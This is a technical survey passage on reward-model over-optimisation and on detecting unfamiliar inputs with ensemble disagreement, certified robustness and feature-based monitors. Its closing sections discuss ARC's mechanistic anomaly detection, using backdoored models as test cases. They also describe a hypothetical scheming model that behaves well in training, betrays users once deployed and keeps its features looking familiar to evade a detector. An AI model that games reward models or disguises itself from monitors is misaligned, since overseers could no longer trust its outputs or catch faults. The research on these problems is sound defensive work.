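Training and search can select for a detector's mistakes even without an attacker. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model therefore has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation moves towards, as well as on existing labels. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

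Ensembles were an early remedy for overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained network. All five trained on the full data, without resampling, but differed in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of their data. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, both to label the training data and to grade the results.

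Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance, which directly penalises disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three methods raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, using the mean still led to over-optimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. Under reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality.

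Disagreement was informative in these experiments. With the wrong labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold while the language model trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

### What the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using human preference labels instead of a gold model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation selected.

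In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original language model. It preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time on average when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when five models with shared pretraining did, and 90% when five with different pretraining did. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean gave similar results to using the mean alone, so most of the gain came from averaging.

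The advantage of separate pretraining fits the argument about shared features. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining also overrated its choice, while models with different pretraining rated it much lower. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point apparently keep many of the same mistakes. Heads on a frozen feature map have even more in common, because they share layers that fine-tuning could have changed.

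Separate pretraining still left some errors that all five members shared, so averaging could not remove them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers.

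A disagreement threshold would be poor at catching the lists even if the heads disagreed about them. Lists make up 8% of familiar answers, so a detector limited to 5% false alarms can't flag every list. The anomaly is how often lists appear, and a detector that scores one answer at a time can't measure that.

### The limit on what disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state the problem algebraically. In the simplest version of their model, each member's score for an answer is the true quality, plus an error c that all J members share, plus an error u that belongs to one member. Averaged over answers,

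variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

An error shared by every ensemble member doesn't affect their disagreement, and no other calculation on the scores can recover it. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the member's error, so if the true quality of some answers were higher by h and every member's error on them were lower by h, all the scores would be the same. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

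They also bound how much selection can exploit the error. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, the winner among K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), apart from a constant that affects all answers to the prompt equally. If v equals the variance of the ensemble's error, then v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), where J is the number of members, σ² is the variance of one member's error, and ρ is the average correlation between members' errors. The table gives the bound for 10,000 answers, in units of σ.

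| Correlation between members' errors | 1 member | 5 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

When ensemble members have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, a hundred are hardly better than one. Members of real ensembles can be strongly correlated. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, they used five models to choose among 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The ensemble overrated answers less than single models did and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No weighting scheme clearly beat the plain average. The answers came from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the gain may be a different size with stronger models.

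The bound also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the next answer's error, given everything seen so far, still has a mean of zero and the same limit on its tails. A search that has learned where the ensemble makes mistakes violates this condition, as does an attacker who uses the detector's replies to choose the next input.

### Newer work on last-layer features

Results for heads on one shared reward model are mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three linear heads did about as well as three complete reward models under reinforcement learning, as scored by a larger gold model. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which linear heads resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles that also varied the internal layers using LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty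 methods and found that the best one depended on the case, but it did not test any of them inside reinforcement learning.

A bound can also come straight from the features, without any heads. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the covariance matrix C of the last-layer features of ordinary answers, meaning those from the language model before reinforcement learning. Let Δ be the difference between the true reward's weights and the fitted ones, and suppose that ΔᵀCΔ ≤ B. For centred features, this limits the average squared error on ordinary answers to B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

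|Δᵀφ(x)| ≤ √B × √(φ(x)ᵀC⁻¹φ(x))

Subtracting the right-hand side from the predicted reward gives the lowest reward consistent with the assumption. In the pet example, C is diag(1, 0.01), and with B = 0.01 the penalty is 0.1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). These penalties equal the heads' standard deviations.

The bound holds for every feature vector at once, so unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval, it stays valid when an optimiser chooses the input. This depends entirely on the assumption that the true reward is linear in the features φ(x). If people dislike something that φ(x) leaves out, an optimiser can choose inputs that contain it without incurring any extra penalty.

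In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity by prediction error instead. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the hidden features of a frozen reward model, then subtract its error from the reward. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n sampling with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. The penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%. The improvement was much smaller when they used features from a random network instead of the reward model's own.

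The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, accuracy at 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward alone, 11.0% with reward and predictability combined, and 22.1% when the system ignored the reward and picked the most predictable answer. Much of the benefit came from avoiding a bad reward model, so the result is weaker evidence for combining a good one with a detector. The answers were also random samples from a language model that had not been trained against the penalty. An optimiser trained against it could search for wrong answers with predictable features. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over ordinary best-of-n sampling only in a simplified linear setting.

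### Defences that come with a proof

Some methods guarantee limits on a detector's output for every small change to an input, including changes chosen to fool it. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) does this for softmax confidence. The method lets each pixel value change by up to a radius ε and follows the resulting ranges through the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer give an upper limit on the confidence for every image within the radius. Training on a collection of unfamiliar images then lowers this limit.

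For CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Bitterwolf and colleagues report little loss of accuracy, whereas certified protection of the class labels usually reduces accuracy a lot. Their method requires stable confidence only around unfamiliar images, so the network can still react sharply to small differences between a cat and a dog. The guarantee covers only changes within the radius around each unfamiliar image checked, and the confidence limit may not be low for every aeroplane.

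The same idea could in principle certify that the heads disagree. If changes within the radius cannot lower the aeroplane's metal feature from 1 to below 0.7, the heads' standard deviation stays at 0.7 kg or more, and a threshold of 0.3 kg catches every altered version. In ordinarily trained networks, though, the ranges usually widen so much from layer to layer that the final limits are useless, so the feature map would need special training before it is frozen.

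Randomised smoothing avoids following ranges through the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, averages a score s that lies between 0 and 1, and applies the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution:

s̃(x) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + noise))

For any network, s̃ changes by at most r/σ when the image moves by a Euclidean distance r. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano, 2022) uses this bound to calibrate prediction sets on clean images and then raise the threshold by r/σ, so that a set still contains the right label with the promised probability after any change of size r. The guarantee requires that the clean calibration and test images be exchangeable and that the change not alter the right label.

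The radii are small. A distance of 0.125 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about half a brightness step. The noise also makes the network less accurate, and the raised threshold makes the sets larger. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out that the original proof ignores the error from averaging over a finite number of noisy copies. When they corrected for this error, the basic method returned sets containing every label, and they needed further changes to make the sets useful.

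Smoothing the ensemble's disagreement would face a similar trade-off. With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a change can move s̃ by 0.5. If a threshold of 0 flags 5% of clean familiar images, the threshold must rise to 0.5 to keep false alarms at 5% when someone tampers with those images. An aeroplane is then certain to be caught after tampering only if its clean score exceeds 1.0, so aeroplanes on which the heads largely agree get no protection. Each noisy copy also needs its own pass through the network, so with 1,000 copies the method loses the low compute requirement that made last-layer heads attractive.

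### Adversarially trained backbones

Freezing a network that already resists small changes to its input takes less computation. Adversarial training produces such networks by altering the training images, within a small limit per pixel, to increase the loss as much as possible. Gillis and colleagues compared one ordinary network with three adversarially trained ones, all using the WideResNet architecture WRN-28-10. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as near out-of-distribution inputs and house numbers from SVHN as far ones. The table shows the AUROC of the heads' mutual information.

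| Frozen network | Accuracy on clean images | Orthogonal heads, near | Orthogonal heads, far | Covariance heads, near | Covariance heads, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.946 |
| Adversarial training, first network | 89.7% | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.908 |
| Adversarial training, second network | 89.4% | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
| Adversarial training, third network | 87.4% | 0.851 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.893 |

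For orthogonal heads, the AUROC on far inputs fell from 0.922 to between 0.836 and 0.875. The covariance heads lost less, and on near inputs two of the three robust networks matched the ordinary one. Gillis and colleagues attribute the losses to weaker features. They note that adversarial training both lowers accuracy and changes the features' geometry, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resistance to small changes.

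The test images were unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures and house numbers, so these figures measure a drawback of adversarial training but not any benefit against altered images. A robust feature map might still make an aeroplane much harder to disguise. Gillis and colleagues did not test this, which would require altering unfamiliar images to lower the heads' disagreement on each of the four networks and comparing how many go undetected.

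## What happens when the model's own training shapes the features?

If the feature map φ gives an image of an aeroplane the same features as an image of a dog, the ensemble can't distinguish them, however many heads it has. Neither can the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest training example or any other score that depends on the input only through φ. This failure can happen without an adversarial attack.

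Nearly identical features cause nearly the same problem. If the weights of linear heads have covariance Σ, moving the features by a distance ε changes the standard deviation of the predictions by at most ε√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. In the pet example λ is 1, so if an aeroplane's features lie 0.05 from a dog's, the standard deviation of the predictions for the aeroplane is within 0.05 kg of that for the dog.

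A similar limit applies to whole populations of inputs. Let τ be the total-variation distance between the feature distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, any detector that uses only these features catches at most 5% + τ of the unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − τ)²/2. If τ is 0.5, those limits are 55% and 0.875.

### What a classifier has no reason to keep

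The usual classification loss depends on the features only through the predicted class probabilities, so it doesn't directly reward keeping information that doesn't help predict the label. Li and colleagues object to classifier-based detectors for this reason. If ear shape is enough to separate cats from dogs, the network can ignore metal, wings and wheels. An aeroplane whose tail fin looks like a pointed ear could then be given the same features as a cat, and all the heads would confidently predict "cat".

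The loss doesn't force the network to discard irrelevant information, though, so some may survive training, and we need experiments to find out how much. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. No training label depended on the difference between a cat and a dog, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

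They also estimated how much information was missing from networks trained on all of ImageNet. They fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. They call the remaining error "irreducible". On a difficult set of new classes, even their largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5%, measured as one minus the AUROC.

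Calling the 5% "irreducible" is too strong, because the classifier was linear. In the earlier example, where the feature is −1 for cats, +1 for dogs and 0 for aeroplanes, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class separates the aeroplanes perfectly. The variance of linear heads can also separate classes that a linear score can't, because it is quadratic in the features. A linear classifier can still separate a great deal with hundreds of features, so the 5% is a useful estimate of the missing information, but not a bound.

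Even if φ(x) contains the right information, the detector has to separate it from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues tried keeping only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. When they chose the best number for each set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components that suited one set made detection worse on others. Bootstrap heads have the same problem, because the training data determine Σ, and Σ determines how much each direction counts.

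### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Feature collapse happens when a network maps unfamiliar inputs into the same region of feature space as familiar ones. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues used handwritten digits as the familiar images and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar ones. They estimated the density of the digits' features and compared its values for the two kinds of image. The values overlapped with two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not with a ResNet-18 trained to preserve distances.

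*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes neural collapse as a tendency of well-trained classifiers. The features of the training inputs in each class move towards the class average, and the averages move to equal distances and angles from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. The last layer's weights line up with these averages, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the input's features.

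Neural collapse can help a detector that measures distance to the nearest class average. If all dog images have nearly the same features, an aeroplane image stands out even when its features differ only slightly from theirs.

Collapse can remove the disagreement between bootstrap heads that out-of-distribution detection relies on. Suppose the collapse is complete and there are 10 classes and 512 features. The training features then take only 10 distinct values, and there are more than 500 directions in which they don't vary. A least-squares head with an intercept, trained to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, fits those 10 points without error. Every resample that includes all the classes therefore gives the same minimum-norm head, so these heads agree on every input.

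Random anchors would make the heads disagree again in the empty directions, but not about an aeroplane whose features exactly matched the average for dogs. Real networks only approach complete collapse, so ordinary bootstrap heads would usually still disagree somewhat.

### Training the network to keep more

One remedy for feature collapse is to train a network whose features roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues state this as a bi-Lipschitz condition:

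K_L × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K_U × distance(x, x′)

If K_L is 0.5 and an aeroplane image is 10 units from the nearest dog image, their features must be at least 5 units apart. The upper limit prevents small changes to the input from causing large changes in the features.

In practice, researchers combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that g stretches distances by at most a factor c. If c is below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These limits loosen quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, the factor for ten blocks is only guaranteed to lie between about 0.001 and 58.

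No continuous network can meet the lower limit everywhere if it has fewer features than its input has values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If such a network maps it to 512 features, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that, around any image and at any chosen distance from it, some pair of exactly opposite changes produces two images with identical features. Training can influence which inputs share features but cannot make every input's features distinct. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because moving a striped cat slightly to the left can change more pixels than adding a small aeroplane to a blue sky.

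The method can still work on realistic images. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features and matched deep ensembles on several benchmarks with a single pass through the network. Gillis and colleagues tested last-layer heads and found that adding spectral normalisation and residual connections to a small network raised the AUROC of orthogonal heads on house numbers from 0.676 to 0.737. The detector still fell well short of heads on stronger networks.

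Developers can also train the network on examples of unfamiliar images, which favors features that retain the information needed to detect them. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give all classes equal probabilities on such images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which don't look much like the training images. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

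Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### How much depends on the feature map

Gillis and colleagues compared detectors on a weak network, with 82% accuracy, and a stronger one, with 94%. Both networks used the same split of CIFAR-10 as before, with five classes held out as near inputs and house numbers as far ones. One detector, which needs no labels, consists of 32 linear outputs called orthonormal certificates. These are trained to stay close to zero on familiar features while their weight vectors stay at right angles to one another. The detector's score is the overall size of the outputs. The table gives the AUROCs.

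| Detector | Weak network, near | Weak network, far | Stronger network, near | Stronger network, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 0.454 | 0.223 | 0.523 | 0.792 |
| Plain heads | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.746 | 0.845 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.771 | 0.869 |

Using the stronger network raised the heads' AUROC by 0.10 to 0.18, while making the heads orthogonal never raised it by more than 0.025. The networks differed in architecture as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't show which property of the features caused the gain.

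The weak network's features did contain information about house numbers, since reversing the certificates' ranking would raise the AUROC from 0.223 to 0.777. The low score therefore resembles feature collapse but isn't a case of it in the strict sense. It arose partly because a long feature vector produces large outputs even if it points in a familiar direction. When Gillis and colleagues refitted the certificates and divided the score by the vector's length, the weak network's AUROC on far inputs rose from 0.218 to 0.511. The same correction lowered the stronger network's AUROC from 0.794 to 0.300, so the best way to score an input depends on the features.

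Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison of 20 scores across three training methods and four image collections. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top classes did best for inputs close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as inputs grew less similar to it. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct the features.

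The degree of neural collapse helped predict which detectors would do well. Its correlation with the detectors' rankings was between 0.31 and 0.68, depending on the training method. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used measurements from VGG-13 to predict good detectors for a different architecture, ResNet-18. The predicted shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 51% to 84%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. The networks made deterministic predictions, with no ensembles of heads, so the benchmark doesn't show where bootstrap heads would rank.

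The choice of detector seems to matter less with large pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested two very different detectors on 59 combinations of frozen network and task. One was the Mahalanobis distance from the overall average, and the other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to measure how typical an input is of its surroundings. On BERT, an older language model, each detector won on a different data set. On larger versions of the newer DINOv3 and Qwen3 models, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly disappeared.

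With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as near unfamiliar data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on a large DINOv3 model, close to the results of networks fine-tuned for the task. DINOv3 learns from images without class labels, so the result fits the argument that training on labels does little to make a network keep other information. However, DINOv3's pretraining data may well have included images similar to the "unfamiliar" classes. An AUROC of 0.943 also leaves an error of nearly 6%, which is compatible with the error Li and colleagues found in their largest model.

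This is encouraging for bootstrap heads because least-squares heads are linked to the Mahalanobis distance. However, Barkley and colleagues did not test whether classification heads would do as well.

### Less disagreement in larger models

Better features don't necessarily produce more disagreement. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch describes how disagreement can shrink as models grow. If the probabilities that single networks assign to "cat" have a variance of 0.04, the averages of separate groups of 12 networks have a variance of only 0.0033. The networks within each group still disagree, but the group's average doesn't show it.

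Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared groupings ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on images of house numbers, and the AUROC slowly fell. The smaller disagreement may not explain this fall by itself, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Noisier scores could account for part of the fall, since the variance was estimated from fewer groups. For normally distributed values, a variance estimate has a typical error of 141% with two values, compared with 29% with 24.

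Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. In a test on MNIST, wider networks did disagree less while their accuracy stayed about the same, but their AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly. Kirsch notes that another group found a significant deterioration on CIFAR-10, and that other explanations could account for the shrinking disagreement. The experiments show that a threshold chosen for a small model may be far too high for a large one, but they used whole networks, so they don't show what happens to heads on a wide frozen feature map.

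More training data can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues put a last-layer Laplace approximation on frozen ResNet-18 features and trained it to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the data grew, the spread of the weights shrank and detection worsened towards that of a single head. They illustrate this with the confidence of the average prediction, which must approach a single head's confidence as the spread vanishes. The variance of least-squares heads is less vulnerable because more data of the same kind shrinks it by about the same factor at every input.

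### When the features change after calibration

Developers may update the network after calibrating the detector. Suppose a retrained network computes the two pet features in the opposite order, and its own last layer compensates for the swap, so its predictions stay the same. But the old heads' predictions now have a standard deviation of 1 kg for an ordinary pet and 0.1 kg for an aeroplane, so the detector flags pets but not aeroplanes.

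A light update is unlikely to swap features, but smaller changes can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero, and the threshold flags 5% of them. If an update stretches all the features by 20% and the threshold stays fixed, the false-alarm rate doubles to about 10%. A 50% stretch raises it to 19%.

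The conformal guarantee no longer applies after the network is updated, because the calibration scores come from the old feature map and the new scores from the updated one. The two sets of scores aren't exchangeable even if all the photographs come from the same distribution. Recomputing the calibration scores with the updated network and resetting the threshold restores the bound on false alarms, provided that the calibration photographs weren't used in the update.

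The bound would hold even with the old heads, because it holds for any score. But those heads would apply their weights to features they never trained on, so they could detect very little, and their spread would no longer estimate sampling error. The developer has to refit the heads as well, which requires another pass through the network for every training input.

Using the detector can also change its inputs, a kind of feedback researchers study as performative prediction. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar users, those users leave, and the developer recalibrates on the ones who remain. The owners of unusual pets leave first. After ten rounds, the false-alarm rate has been 5% every time, as promised, but 40% of the users the detector was supposed to accept have left because of it.

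### Choosing among feature maps

A developer often has many feature maps to choose from, such as different layers or training checkpoints. For one map fixed in advance, a calibration set can provide a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% probability. This guarantee no longer holds for the chosen map if the developer calibrates 200 maps on the same photographs and keeps the one that seems to detect the most. A threshold that is too low by chance makes a map look more sensitive, so the selection favours maps whose false-alarm rate is above 5%.

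The guarantee has to cover every map that could have been selected. The probability that at least one of 200 thresholds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are correlated. To keep that sum at 0.05, each threshold may fail with probability at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

This correction makes the detector less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a single map, the detector can flag an input if at most 38 calibration scores equal or exceed the input's score. With 200 maps, the limit is 27. The average false-alarm rate falls from 3.9% to 2.8%, and the detector misses some unfamiliar inputs that it would have caught without the correction. Splitting the photographs works better in this case. If the developer chooses the map with 500 of them and calibrates it on the other 500, no correction is needed, and the average false-alarm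 rate is 3.4%.

The correction for 200 maps assumes that the developer listed them in advance. If the results for one map influence which map the developer trains next, the list has to include every map that could have resulted. Ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback can lead to 1,024 different final maps, even if nothing else varies. Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. The simplest solution is again to keep a calibration set that nobody uses until the choice of map is final.

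### Training against the detector

Developers might also add the detector's score to the training loss, so that the model learns to cause less disagreement. The feature map would then depend on the detector, and also on the calibration data if the threshold entered the loss. The classical theorem requires the training examples to be independent given the feature map, and conformal calibration requires a score chosen without the calibration data. Training against the detector can break both conditions, whether or not it makes the model any worse.

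Scoring a fresh calibration set with the final feature map would restore the limit on false alarms, but it wouldn't ensure detection. Training could lower the score by stopping the unwanted behaviour or by making the features that accompany it look familiar. The experiments with last-layer heads don't show which effect dominates, because the researchers froze their networks before fitting the heads.

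*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, warns of a related danger in training a model to lower an estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Unless the estimate is very reliable, training may lower it by exploiting its errors, without reducing the risk.

A model might also shape its own features strategically, though this is more speculative. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a hypothetical video predictor that is accurate during training only because accuracy helps it survive, and that deliberately gives false answers once deployed. If such a model also had information about the detector, it might keep its features looking familiar. This would affect the theorems in the same way as training against the detector, since φ would again depend on the detector. Experiments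 with frozen image classifiers provide no evidence about whether real models could control their features this way.

### Keeping the detector separate

The most direct response is to use the detector only for monitoring and never for training. But its results can still influence the model through the developer's choices. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a faulty model, and the detector flags 90% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, the share of faulty models falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If the detector gives each model the same result every time, running it again can't identify the faulty ones that remain. An independent check would need a second detector that played no part in the selection.

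Another response is to compute the score from a separately trained network, whose features don't change when the main model trains. Reward-model experiments by Coste and colleagues give this some support, but those by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that even separately pretrained networks would share some errors.

A separate network also needs its own pass for every input. Barkley and colleagues added only about 5.4 milliseconds per input when they ran ReSCOPED on features that the language model Qwen3-4B had already computed. A separate network's features also don't show what the main model does with the input, so they may look ordinary when an ordinary request triggers a hidden fault in the main model.

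### Examining how the model produced its output

ARC's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for unusual causes of an output instead of unusual inputs. Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. A thief could also make it appear by tampering with the cameras. The model's predictions may look the same in both cases, but ARC hopes that different computations inside the model produce them.

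The method would find an explanation of why the model predicts a visible diamond on the training data. For each new input, it would then check how much of the output that explanation accounts for. ARC points out that a model can handle a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an abnormal way. Bootstrap heads would tend to flag the strange input and miss the ordinary one, unless the abnormal processing showed up in the last-layer features.

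ARC suggests testing such methods on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. When an input activates the trigger, the detector has to flag the output as having an unusual cause. This test has a clear right answer, but the general method still lacks an adequate definition of an explanation, which is essential to it. ARC acknowledged this in 2022, and also that finding explanations might be impossible.

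The former ARC researcher sets out further doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A harmless new situation can also change the cause of an output. If a thief arrives with an unfamiliar drill and the AI system guarding the vault stops the theft in a new way, the method might raise a false alarm. The method might also miss a betrayal by a scheming model. If the model behaved well in training because that served its long-term goals, and later betrays its users for the same purpose, one could say it acts for its usual reason. The researcher adds that nobody has a working algorithm or a clear idea of what one would look like.

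One proposal for telling tampering from harmless novelty is to remove some of the system's actions and predict again what the cameras would show. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas half-finished protection would normally leave the cameras in agreement. But if a thief is also trying to tamper with the cameras, removing half of an honest system's protective actions could produce the same contradiction. The number of subsets to choose from also grows exponentially with the number of actions.

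Simpler methods already exist for real models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models that had learned to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

ARC's plans have since moved towards studying training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at ARC, describes a hoped-for method that would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to better estimate how the model will behave. Such a method would track features as they form, whereas a bootstrap ensemble uses only the finished feature map.
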